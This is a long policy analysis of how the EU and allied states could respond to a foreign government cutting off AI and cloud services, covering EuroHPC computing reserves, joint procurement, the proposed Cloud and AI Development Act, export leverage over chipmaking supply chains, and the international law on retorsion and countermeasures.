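The clause gives the Union a right to call on machines but does not reserve any. It sets no number of accelerators and no deadline, and leaves the details to access conditions that EuroHPC's governing board adopts. Only the Union can make the request, so Portugal could not use the clause alone, and Canada or Japan could not use it at all. The clause appears in an article on the Union's own computing time, which is at most 50% on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones, and the hosting countries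 control the rest.

The planned AI gigafactories would be far larger. In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven, four with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 accelerators, and the pool of 12,000 in the worked example would be 2% of that.

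None of this capacity exists yet. Bidding for the three largest sites closed on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC extended the deadline for the other four to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Brookings expects the first sites to open around the middle of 2028. Open Future notes that only about €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, and the rest depends on a long-term budget that member states have not yet agreed. The chips will probably be American, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). A US ban on chip exports before 2028 could therefore stop the sites from opening.

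The January 2026 amendment that created the gigafactories, also on EUR-Lex, requires computing resources to be reserved for EU-funded research projects. For strategic and security uses, it requires the governing board to write specific rules. The board could use those rules to add an emergency reservation, with a fixed number of accelerators, a deadline in hours and a list of users who must give up capacity. To do this, it would need the Union's agreement and a qualified majority of the participating member states.

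The capacity would be large enough. The Union may pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, or buy computing time of the same value, and it receives computing time in proportion to its contribution. At a site with 75,000 accelerators, the maximum contribution would give it the equivalent of 12,750 accelerators running around the clock, slightly more than the whole six-state pool.

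## What can joint purchasing do before and during a cut-off?

Reserved capacity can keep a member's most important systems running for weeks or months, but it doesn't give the member a new supplier. Governments can help create one because they are very large customers. Coordinated procurement is public purchasing that several states pool, align or commit in advance. Before a cut-off, states can promise to buy from alternative suppliers, which gives those suppliers a reason to invest. During a cut-off, they can buy scarce replacements together instead of bidding against each other. They can also stop buying from the firms of a state that is coercing one of them.

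### How a binding commitment works

A company that wants to compete with the big American cloud providers has to build data centres before it has many customers, and banks are wary of lending to it. Signed orders make banks much more willing to lend. Suppose several governments sign five-year contracts worth a total of €200 million a year with one provider, which spends €60 million a year on staff and electricity. The remaining €140 million a year could repay a loan of about €570 million over five years at 7% interest. A cautious bank would lend less, but without the contracts it might lend nothing.

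Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea make such promises together. Each government would commit a defined share of its purchasing, in named categories, over a fixed period, and would open its tenders to the other members' suppliers. A defined share stops a minister from claiming success with one token order. Named categories show suppliers what to build. Brookings would start with critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. The period has to be long enough for a supplier to recover its investment. Reciprocal access gives suppliers a bigger market and discourages governments from breaking their promise, since their own firms could lose access to the other members' tenders.

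EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6% of the EU's GDP. Committing 1% of this spending would provide €20 billion a year, or €100 billion over five years. By comparison, the tender for AI gigafactories offers up to €10 billion of public money in total. Most of the committed money would come from budgets that governments have already approved, so the EU would not need new taxes or joint borrowing.

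But most of the €2 trillion goes on things like roads, buildings and medicines. If, for illustration, digital technology made up 5% of it, governments would spend €100 billion a year on technology, and the €20 billion would be a fifth of that. By contrast, 1% of the technology budget alone would be only €1 billion a year, so governments making a pledge have to state which budget the percentage applies to.

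The extra cost to taxpayers is the difference in price. If alternative suppliers charged 20% more for the same service, €20 billion would buy what now costs €16.7 billion, so the commitment would cost taxpayers about €3.3 billion a year. Some of that would be worth paying as insurance, but governments could end up paying it for years to a supplier that never improves.

So far the purchases have been tiny by comparison. Raconteur's *EU restricts US cloud services plan* reports that the European Commission has awarded four European provider groups a six-year, €180 million contract for its own cloud services. The contract gives the providers a reference to show other customers, but each group's average of €7.5 million a year would not pay for a data centre.

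### Airbus and Gaia-X

Airbus is the usual example of what early orders can do. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build a wide-body airliner, and state-owned Air France ordered six in 1971, a year before the first one flew. Sales were poor for several years after the aircraft entered service in 1974, but picked up after the American airline Eastern placed a large order in 1978. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. The launch orders kept the programme going until foreign airlines decided they wanted the aircraft.

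Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a Franco-German project announced in 2019 to link European cloud providers into one federated system. Airbus had a company with its own balance sheet, binding orders from customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft, while Gaia-X had an association that wrote standards, little capital and no product for which any one party was responsible. Gaia-X never produced a European competitor to the American providers. According to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Gaia-X probably had little to do with much of that fall, since it started late in the period and had no money to spend on customers.

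Gaia-X says its labels for trustworthy cloud services now work and that the first providers have reached the highest of three levels, which may well be true. The labels help buyers find suitable services but don't require anyone to buy them.

### Buying together in an emergency

In the spring of 2020 governments outbid each other for face masks. EU members avoided this with COVID-19 vaccines by buying together. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had started negotiating as a group, but in June 2020 the Commission took over on behalf of all 27 members, who agreed not to hold separate talks with the same manufacturers. Small countries got vaccines at the same time as large ones, and by the end of August 2021, 70% of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated.

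Joint buying also had drawbacks. The EU signed its main contracts later than Britain and the United States, and AstraZeneca expected to deliver only about 100 million of the 300 million doses it had planned for the first half of 2021. After this shortfall, the Commission agreed to buy up to 1.8 billion more doses from Pfizer and BioNTech, far more than Europeans wanted, and governments threw many away.

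The EU's joint gas purchasing began too late to be much of a test. In August 2022, as European countries rushed to fill their storage without Russian gas, the price rose above €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level before the crisis. The EU then set up AggregateEU, a platform that pools companies' demand and matches it with suppliers outside Russia. Its first tender, in May 2023, matched 10.9 billion cubic metres, but by then the price was below €40. Companies negotiated the contracts themselves and did not have to buy, so it is hard to say how much extra gas the platform brought to Europe.

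In a technology cut-off, several members might seek spare accelerators from the same few European providers at once. A joint framework contract signed beforehand would help by fixing the price and letting any member place orders when it needed to. Members could also adopt the vaccine scheme's rule against separate negotiations, which matters most when the shortage is worst. However, a joint contract cannot restore access to a model that only one company runs.

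### Refusing to buy

Governments have withheld purchases mostly in trade disputes, and the results are not encouraging. In March 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario cancelled a Starlink contract worth about C$100 million in response to American tariffs. Remote homes lost the internet connections they had been promised, and there is no sign that the cancellation changed American policy. That June the EU shut Chinese companies out of large public tenders for medical devices because China favoured its own manufacturers, and within weeks China imposed similar limits on European companies.

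A state that has just lost one American service and still depends on others is badly placed to boycott American companies. Its allies are freer to do so, though they too would give up services they chose for good reasons. Postponing new contracts hurts buyers much less than cancelling existing ones.

A boycott would also have punished Anthropic for the Commerce Department's June order, which the company opposed. The argument for a boycott is that companies that lose sales will lobby their own government, which listens to them more than to foreign ministers. This may work when the supplier state cares about exports, but it is slow. The EU can also exclude a coercing state's firms from tenders under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but only after it determines that there has been coercion.

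### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order. It is the most ambitious attempt so far to reduce dependence through public purchasing, although it sets conditions on suppliers and includes no commitment to buy a fixed amount. The proposal centres on four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. Member states would assess which public activities matter for public order and which level each activity needs.

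| Level | Public activities | Main conditions | Can a foreign-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All those without a higher requirement | A company established in the EU, with its equipment and customers' data there | Usually, unless its home country makes it report software flaws before attackers use them |
| 2 | Those that matter for public order, depending on the risk | Staff and technical support in the EU as well | Yes, if it can show that no foreign state can disrupt the service, reach the data or impose sanctions through it |
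| 3 | As for level 2, at higher risk | EU ownership and control, and staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises its home country |
| 4 | The most sensitive, about 1% of public services by the Commission's estimate | No foreign control over how the software develops | No |

The 1% estimate comes from Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. An authority could ignore the levels if no suitable service existed, a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or the cost would be disproportionate.

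Level 2 is the most relevant to a cut-off. An American-owned provider in Ireland would have to prove that its parent could not make it carry out an American sanctions order, yet American law obliges the parent to make it comply. The provider could perhaps hand day-to-day control to an independent European company, but auditors would have to decide whether this was enough. Providers at this level that rely on foreign software would also need a written plan for replacing that software if a foreign government restricted it, which may help more in a cut-off than any declaration that they are independent.

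Public buyers would also have to give some weight to a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry, such as its use of European software or hardware. These criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive", and the draft suggests giving them at most 15 of 120 points, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). A European bidder that was much worse or more expensive would still lose. Brookings calls the proposal a small step that will not necessarily change what governments buy.

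The proposal would let the Commission buy technology jointly for member states. Once at least two of them had signed an agreement with it, the Commission could arrange contracts for cloud services, data centres, software and AI systems on behalf of national authorities, or buy the services itself and resell them. In exceptional circumstances it could donate them. If an authority asked to join a purchasing scheme already under way, the Commission would have to decide within ten working days whether to admit it, and latecomers could add up to 50% to the quantities first planned.

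An authority that had asked to join on 15 June 2026 might have waited until 29 June, the day before the American controls ended. Two weeks is quick for public purchasing, but authorities would do better to join before a cut-off. Norway, Switzerland and EU candidate countries could take part without a new treaty, but the proposal makes no similar provision for Britain, Canada or Japan.

None of this is law yet. On 11 November 2026, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the two members of the European Parliament leading work on the bill, presented a draft report. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that it is not the Parliament's final position. Solier and van Lanschot want one EU-wide list of which activities need which level, so that tax records and critical health information would be at level 3 everywhere. According to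 techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also extend the levels to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy, and they recommend giving organisations six months to leave services that don't comply. They would keep defence and national security in the law, while the Council's draft leaves both out.

The member states have not agreed on a position. Telecoms ministers took note of a progress report on 1 December, according to TASR's *Ministerstvo*. Afterwards Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reported clear agreement that Europe should reduce its dependence while keeping its market open (Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026)). The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027. Under the Commission's text, most of it would apply a year later, so it would do little for any state cut off before the end of 2028.

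### Protectionism, or too little protection?

British companies have more to lose from the levels than most. techUK, which represents Britain's technology industry, estimates that the law would cost the British economy £19.6 billion to £22.3 billion over five years if British firms lost access to contracts at levels 3 and 4. The group has an interest in a high figure, and its estimate assumes that the Commission grants Britain no recognition. But its complaint is reasonable, because a law meant to reduce dependence on three American companies would also shut out firms from a close ally that also depends on them.

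Solier and van Lanschot reply that they want Europe to be able to choose its suppliers, and that they welcome foreign investment. Van Lanschot's main point is that critical systems run on other countries' technology, and "someone else can switch it off". This is a good argument for levels 2 to 4, which deal with that risk, but a weaker one for giving points to European hardware in every tender for an innovative cloud service, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy.

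Recognition could settle much of the dispute with Britain, Japan and other allies. To recognise a country for level 3, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that it protects personal data adequately, keeps its market open to EU cloud providers and cannot compel its companies to degrade or disrupt a service. Read strictly, the last condition could exclude almost any country with a sanctions law. The Commission will therefore probably have to judge how a country would use its powers against the EU, which is as much a political question as a legal one.

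Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* argues that the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) sets no explicit barrier to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that its exception for disproportionate costs could let many organisations stay with them. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) leave a bigger gap by excluding hardware from the four levels, so a service could reach level 4 while running entirely on Nvidia chips.

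It is defensible that the law doesn't require European AI chips, because installed chips keep working after an export ban and there are almost no European ones to buy. The Commission has proposed a separate Chips Act 2.0, which Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) describes as shifting the emphasis towards creating demand for chips.

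The levels also fit AI models poorly. The draft applies them to cloud services and deals with AI systems mainly through the 15 points for contributing to Europe's industry. It is unclear whether a model that a ministry uses over the internet would count as a cloud service. If it didn't, the law would do little about the kind of dependence the June order exposed.

Cost is the most serious practical objection. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected an earlier version of the impact assessment, then let the proposal go ahead in May 2026 but asked officials to include the cost of moving to new providers in the summary of costs and benefits (Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*). techUK warns that a six-month deadline would create more demand for European services than providers could meet. That is probably right, and some applications could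 not move that fast even if the data centres were ready.

### What procurement law allows

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement limits governments' ability to reserve contracts for allies. Its members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, must treat each other's suppliers equally in the purchases it covers. China has not joined, so the agreement gives Chinese companies no such right. An EU tender that favoured Japanese cloud providers over American ones because of their nationality would probably break the agreement. European, Japanese and South Korean companies can already compete for many of each other's contracts, so reciprocal access would help mainly with purchases outside the agreement, such as much defence equipment.

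The agreement lets a government take any action "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only for arms and for purchases that are indispensable for national security or defence. A military cloud would easily qualify, but claiming this exception for a city's parking permits would be absurd. A second exception allows measures necessary to protect public order, provided that they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. CADA's drafters probably had this second exception in mind when they tied levels 2 to 4 to "the preservation of public order".

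Brookings wants governments to use the security exceptions "aggressively" and to base their rules on security, performance and reciprocity rather than on nationality alone. The safest rule specifies the outcome to prevent. For example, a tender could require that a service keep running for 12 months after any foreign government orders the supplier to stop. American companies could bid on the same terms as everyone else, and those that had given a working copy of the system to an independent operator might win. Losing bidders could still challenge the tender in national courts, and a case could delay the contract, but the government would have a much better defence than if it had chosen suppliers by nationality.

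### Buying better terms instead

Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, doubts that mid-sized countries should spend much on replacing imports. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that these countries cannot build the best AI themselves but need it, because companies, governments and armies with weaker systems will lose to those with stronger ones. Purchasing rules that protect a national champion then force a country's own institutions to use worse tools. Leicht's example is French civil servants who begin meetings by struggling with French video software and end up switching to the phone.

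Leicht would rather negotiate better imports, and distinguishes three risks that need different remedies. If a supplier keeps raising prices, the customer needs software that lets it switch between models. If suppliers ration scarce computing power, the customer needs providers in several countries. The most serious risk is an outright cut-off, which Leicht thinks no country can avoid entirely at a tolerable cost. To prepare for one, Leicht recommends secure national infrastructure for the most sensitive uses and a weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback. Governments would put the rest into long-term framework agreements with the leading developers, covering their own use and their companies'.

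Leicht has also co-written a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, so the advice suits American interests too, though that does not make it wrong. The argument is strongest for uses where a slightly better model decides the outcome, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does. It is weaker for sorting hospital scans or paying pensions, where a good model with reliable access is usually better than an excellent one that might be cut off.

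The June order also shows that negotiating with companies cannot rule out a cut-off. Leicht calls a cut-off "a nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time, but Washington used one over a single reported jailbreak. A framework agreement can protect a customer from price rises and partly from rationing, but only the supplier state can promise not to cut the customer off.

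Brookings would have allies keep buying from American suppliers, while Leicht suggests that European allies could keep a company such as the French developer Mistral viable as a joint fallback. A 1% commitment fits both views, since it could pay for the fallback and leave governments free to import the best models for most other work. The allies could also negotiate import contracts together and ask for terms that none of them would get alone, such as advance notice of withdrawal where the law permits it, or a copy of an older model that keeps running on their own machines.

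## What pressure can allies apply through exports and market access, and is it lawful?

Computing reserves and joint purchasing help the state that has lost a service, but they put little pressure on the supplier state. The remaining options put economic pressure on the supplier state until it restores the service. Allies can restrict its companies' access to their markets or withhold goods it needs. Both options also hurt the allies, and some of these measures are lawful only as a response to an unlawful act.

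### The EU's ten measures

Annex I of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is the most detailed published list of such measures. It contains ten kinds, which the Commission may normally use only after the Council has found coercion and talks have failed.

| What the EU may restrict or impose | What this could do to a foreign cloud or AI supplier |
|---|---|
| Customs duties | Nothing directly, because online services do not pass through customs; the supplier state's other exporters would pay |
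| Imports and exports of goods, and payments for them | Withhold chipmaking machines and parts, even those already under export control |
| Goods in transit, and internal rules on goods | Delay servers and chips on their way through European ports |
| Public contracts | Shut the supplier out of tenders, or lower its score |
| Services | Limit cloud, software, advertising and AI subscriptions |
| Foreign investment | Block new data centres and takeovers |
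| Intellectual property rights | Cut the supplier's income from patents and copyright |
| Banking, insurance and capital markets | Make it harder to raise money in Europe |
| Sales of chemicals | Almost nothing |
| Sales of food, plants and animal products | Nothing directly, though farm exporters often have political influence |

Limits on services would hit an American cloud or AI company hardest, but Article 11 of the regulation makes them difficult to choose. It requires the Commission to prefer measures that are effective and do little harm inside the EU, and to consider whether Europeans could find other suppliers. Europeans often could not find other suppliers of cloud services, so a levy on those services would raise costs for users such as European hospitals long before it caused Amazon to lose customers. Online advertising would be an easier target, since European businesses can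 advertise elsewhere.

American technology companies also sell in Europe largely through subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland, which count as European companies. The Commission may restrict these subsidiaries' services only if leaving them out would make the response too weak, for example because the parent could route its sales through them. Where a measure affects licences or permits, the Commission must start with future applications, then move to pending ones. It may go beyond these only in exceptional circumstances.

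Suspending intellectual property rights would be less powerful than it sounds, because a government that stopped protecting a closed AI model's copyright would still not have a copy of the model. The measure would do more damage to film studios and drug companies. In 2007 the World Trade Organization (WTO) let Antigua suspend up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights in a dispute over online gambling, but Antigua never used the permission.

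### What allies could withhold

An export position is a good or technology that others need from a state, together with that state's policy on selling it. The most useful positions are those where restricting sales hurts the buyer a lot but the seller little. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, notes that rare earths are a tiny share of Chinese exports but that customers cannot replace them. It wants Europe to look for similar positions among its own machine tools, measuring instruments and lithography machines.

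The table compares the four positions that matter most for chips. The market shares for Japan and South Korea are common industry estimates. The timings for materials and memory are rough, because companies do not publish how much stock they hold.

| Position | Share of the world market | Who licenses exports | When withholding would hurt | What the target could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography | All extreme ultraviolet machines and most advanced older ones | The Dutch government | After a year or more | Use stockpiles, copy older machines, or withhold American parts |
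| German optics and lasers | All the main mirrors and lasers in those extreme ultraviolet machines | The German government | Later still, since ASML would run short first | The same, and restrict German firms' sales |
| Japanese materials and equipment | About nine-tenths of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on chips, and of the machines that apply it | The Japanese trade ministry | After weeks or months for materials | Draw on stocks and approve other suppliers, which can take years |
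| Korean memory | About four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, in 2025 | The South Korean trade ministry | After weeks or months | Expand production at Micron over several years, or withhold equipment |

The best-documented case of export pressure involves the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, so Chinese chipmakers bought older deep ultraviolet machines instead. They spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 of these older machines now run in Chinese factories, and Huawei uses them to make its AI chips.

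A ban on sales of new DUV machines would do little for some time, because Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. Withholding repairs would work sooner. Without ASML's engineers, Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Even that might not stop them, since they could take the machines apart and copy them. McGuire (2025) told the US Congress that chipmaking equipment is uniquely hard for China to produce, but Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect the machines China already has to print millions of advanced chips in 2026. Both claims can be true, because equipment controls slow a determined buyer down without necessarily stopping it. That is useful in a long rivalry but of little help to an ally that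 needs its software back within a month.

The cost to the Netherlands would be high. ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, about €10.8 billion. Its finance chief has said a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14% to 15%, roughly €4.7 billion. Estimates are more usually $1 billion to $1.5 billion in lost service income. ASML has an interest in giving a high estimate, but customers who could not get repairs might well stop buying new machines too.

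The Dutch have more leverage over the United States, but using it is riskier. American chip factories need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. But ASML develops and builds the light source for those machines in San Diego, so the US government could halt production with an order to one plant.

Washington may also decide how the Dutch use their position. The MATCH Act, the bill in the US Congress on allies' export controls, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, including a ban on servicing. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their machines. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a Reuters report that the Dutch would consider countermeasures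 with the EU if the bill became law (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Besides sovereignty and sales, the Dutch government has a practical reason to resist, because once it has withdrawn repairs at Washington's request, it can no longer threaten Beijing with withdrawing them.

Germany's position depends on the Dutch one. Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines (UA.News, *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*), and Trumpf makes the lasers that drive the extreme ultraviolet light source. If Germany stopped Zeiss from delivering, ASML would be the first company to suffer. Zeiss and Trumpf also treat China as an important market and production base, and CER (2024), a paper from the Centre for European Reform, described Germany as reluctant to accept ever more American requests for restrictions.

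Withholding Japanese materials would hurt much faster, because factories use them up every day. The best evidence comes from July 2019, when Japan tightened licensing of three chip materials for South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Samsung and SK Hynix kept producing, partly from stocks. South Korean firms soon made more of their own hydrogen fluoride, a gas that etches and cleans chips, and Japanese sales of it to South Korea fell by more than four-fifths within two years. Photoresist, another of the three materials, was much harder to replace. The controls exposed South Korea's dependence on Japan but also lost Japan part of the market, even though it never imposed a full ban.

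Withholding memory would work about as quickly as withholding materials, since Nvidia cannot ship an AI chip without it. Micron, the American producer, would need years to build enough factories to replace SK Hynix and Samsung. But the two South Korean companies depend on American chipmaking equipment, and they have needed American permission to bring it into their large factories in China. They also earn a lot from Nvidia, so an export ban would cost South Korea one of its best markets.

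Each allied government controls its own exports. Even within the EU, dual-use export licensing is a national power, and MERICS found that member states struggled to coordinate controls even against Russia. ECFR points out that the Commission could get around this for a time by using the Anti-Coercion Instrument to add its own export licences or quotas. ECFR also warns that the costs of an export ban fall on very few places and are hard to share. If a servicing ban cost ASML €4.7 billion a year, that would be about €10 per EU resident, but most of the loss would fall on ASML and its suppliers around Eindhoven. *Brussels hold'em* (Gehrke, 2025) proposes a fund paid for with tariffs and fines on foreign companies, which would make such a ban easier for the Dutch to accept.

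### Adding the positions together

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, proposes in *Collective Resilience* (2023) that states China has bullied should promise to retaliate jointly if it coerces any one of them. In his testimony to Congress, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics* (2023), he tries to measure how much leverage states would have if they acted together.

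Cha used 2022 United Nations trade data to count the goods that China imports mostly from the 18 countries it had targeted since 2008, and made a second count for the G7 plus Australia.

| Group | China's dependence on it for the item | Number of items | Value of China's imports in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 targeted countries | More than 70% | 412 | $46.7 billion |
| 18 targeted countries | More than 80% | 279 | $30.9 billion |
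| 18 targeted countries | More than 90% | 169 | $12.8 billion |
| G7 and Australia | More than 70% | 395 | $37.2 billion |
| G7 and Australia | More than 90% | Almost 160 | $7.5 billion |

China imported about $2.7 trillion of goods in 2022, so even the largest of these figures is less than 2% of the total. But the type of goods matters more than their share of imports, because a factory may be unable to run without a cheap part. China buys over 90% of its imported silver powder, an ingredient of solar panels, from Japan. It also relies on the United States for over 80% of its imported Kentucky bluegrass seed, which it sows on football pitches, and on Britain, Japan and France for whisky and brandy. Losing the silver powder might slow solar panel production, but China could manage without Scotch whisky.

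The method counts imports but not what Chinese factories could make instead. Cha accepts that domestic production could replace some of the goods, though at significant cost. The count covers the G7 and Australia but not the Netherlands or South Korea, so it omits ASML's machines and Korean memory chips. That omission understates what a well-chosen group could do. But 87 of the 395 items and $11.5 billion of the value come from the United States, and allies could not count on these in a dispute with Washington. Without them, the group would have 308 items worth $25.6 billion.

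The leverage may also be shrinking. Leshner (2026) reports that the United States, the EU and Japan together accounted for 73% of the value of China's trade dependencies in 2001 but 35% in 2022. The two measures are not the same, but allies would need to recheck a threat based on 2022 data before relying on it.

Cha expects some states to leave the work to others and small states to fear that China would single them out, so the proposal starts with the G7 and Australia. It aims to deter China, as NATO's Article 5 aims to deter attack, so if it worked no member would have to withhold exports. According to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, Cha and co-authors published a book in 2026 that extends the evidence to more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure.

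Critics doubt that the plan is needed or that it would work. Drezner, a political scientist, replied that most targets of Chinese pressure made at most symbolic concessions and did not change sides. If so, allies would be risking a trade war to stop pressure that mostly fails. *Managing the Challenges of the Global Economy Without Breaking It* (Katada, 2026) adds that China seldom announces coercion, so members would argue over whether to act. Katada also argues that companies find ways around bans. She fears a spiral of retaliation that would break up world trade, and prefers diversification. Japan cut its reliance on Chinese rare earths from over 90% to between 50% and 60% in the four years after 2010.

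Cold War experience supports the worry about companies. Western states coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that its list of controlled goods kept growing, which made enforcement harder and gave suppliers more reason to defect. The Soviet Union also got around the controls through smuggling, spying and purchases through third countries. But CoCom aimed to deny technology for decades, while a response to a cut-off would need to last only until the service came back. Smugglers would have less time to organise, but buyers could also simply wait for the controls to end.

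### Should allies threaten to use these positions?

The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks Europe should apply this kind of pressure. Its policy briefs call points of leverage "cards". Gehrke's brief on the United States sorts Europe's cards into trade, digital services, critical technology, finance and travel, and scores each from 1 to 10 for the damage it would do to Europe. A later brief on China, by Gehrke and Nina Schmelzer, scores each card by how far it would escalate the conflict, from private warnings and new investigations at the lowest level to near-total decoupling at the highest. Neither brief recommends particular cards.

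One argument for "escalate to negotiate" is that a supplier can cut a state off in days, while finding new suppliers takes years. ECFR says the state needs some way to make the other side hesitate in the meantime. Governments also cannot predict which supplier will matter. Few had worried about Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, until the shutdown of one packaging factory in China disrupted car production around the world. ECFR also credits quick American counter-escalation for the October 2025 truce on rare earths, and says European diplomacy had achieved little.

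That example is ambiguous. *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the EU's security think tank EUISS, describes the same months as a Chinese success, in which mineral controls forced Washington to bargain over security restrictions it had called non-negotiable. Each side probably retreated because the other controlled a good it could not replace. Escalation is much riskier for a state that controls no such good. EUISS still wants Europe to activate the Anti-Coercion Instrument and build up more industrial niches of its own.

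Brookings, by contrast, argues against using allied exports to pressure the United States. It accepts that American technology depends on European, Japanese and Korean lithography, materials and memory, but says that treating these as "instruments of pressure" would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid. It recommends making the mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that all sides have a reason for restraint. It expects that even a cautious coalition could face American pressure through security relationships, or tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment.

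The two positions are close, because a government that publishes a map of what America buys from it has already hinted at what it could withhold. They disagree over whether to state the threat openly, and the better answer depends on the supplier state. An American cut-off can take effect the same evening, while a Dutch ban on exporting machines would take a year or more to hurt, so the allies would suffer for months before their own threat had any effect. European governments also rely on American weapons and intelligence. Gehrke's brief leaves out military cooperation, although Washington could retaliate most painfully there. These points favour Brookings' advice on the United States, but allies should still prepare measures in private.

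Restricting market access is probably a better threat against American companies than restricting exports, because lost sales would show up in their next quarterly results. Dezernat Zukunft's *Europe's Trump Cards* lists a $10 trillion European consumer market among the continent's strengths, along with uranium enrichment and turbines. ECFR's case is stronger against China, because Europe does not rely on China for its defence. But Chinese mineral controls can stop European factories within weeks, so Europe would need mineral stockpiles to back any threat.

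### What a state may do without breaking the law

International law divides responses into two kinds, retorsion and countermeasures. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as recalling an ambassador, ending voluntary aid, refusing to sign a new agreement or, where no treaty prevents it, buying software elsewhere. Retorsion needs no justification, so any number of allies can use it to support the state that was cut off. A countermeasure breaks an obligation and is lawful only as a response to another state's unlawful act.

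The legality of the cut-off itself matters, and a cut-off is often lawful. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American economic pressure on Nicaragua, including an end to aid, a 90% cut in its sugar quota and a trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. The United Nations General Assembly had declared in 1970 that states must not use economic measures to coerce each other. Jackson and Paddeu (2025), in *'To deter and counteract economic coercion'*, consider it arguable that some economic coercion is unlawful, but the boundary remains unclear.

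Under Article 8(4) of the EU's anti-coercion regulation, the EU may break its obligations to another country only to the extent that the country's measure is internationally wrongful. If the measure is coercive under EU law but lawful under international law, the EU has to choose responses that its treaties already allow.

The conditions for countermeasures come from the articles on state responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law. A countermeasure must

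- target only the state that broke the law, and aim to make it comply, not to punish it (Article 49)
- involve no force and violate no fundamental human rights (Article 50)
- be in proportion to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights it affected (Article 51)
- follow a request to comply, notice and an offer to negotiate, except that urgent steps may come sooner (Article 52)
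- stop once the other state has complied (Article 53).

A proportionate response need not match the original harm in money. After France stopped a Pan Am flight because the airline had changed to a smaller aircraft in London, the United States planned to bar some Air France flights. Arbitrators accepted the plan in 1978, partly because an important principle was at stake. The EU's own rule is stricter, requiring that its measures "not exceed the level of injury to the Union", though it also considers how grave the coercion was. A cut-off that did modest damage, such as the one in June 2026, would justify only a modest reply even if it were unlawful.

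### Trade rules and the security exception

WTO rules cap tariffs on goods and ban most restrictions on goods exports, but they contain no general ban on restricting exports of services. An order that cuts foreigners off from an AI model may therefore break no clear WTO rule, while an ally that responded by banning sales of chipmaking machines would break one unless an exception applied.

The exception governments use most is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, but only after checking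 that an emergency existed, and it held that political or economic differences were not enough on their own. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

A countermeasure is also hard to defend on security grounds, because a state taking one must announce that it wants the other side to change course. If Dutch ministers announced that they were withholding machines until Portugal got its software back, their opponents could argue that they were bargaining rather than protecting security. A restriction justified only on security grounds would have to make sense even after the software was restored.

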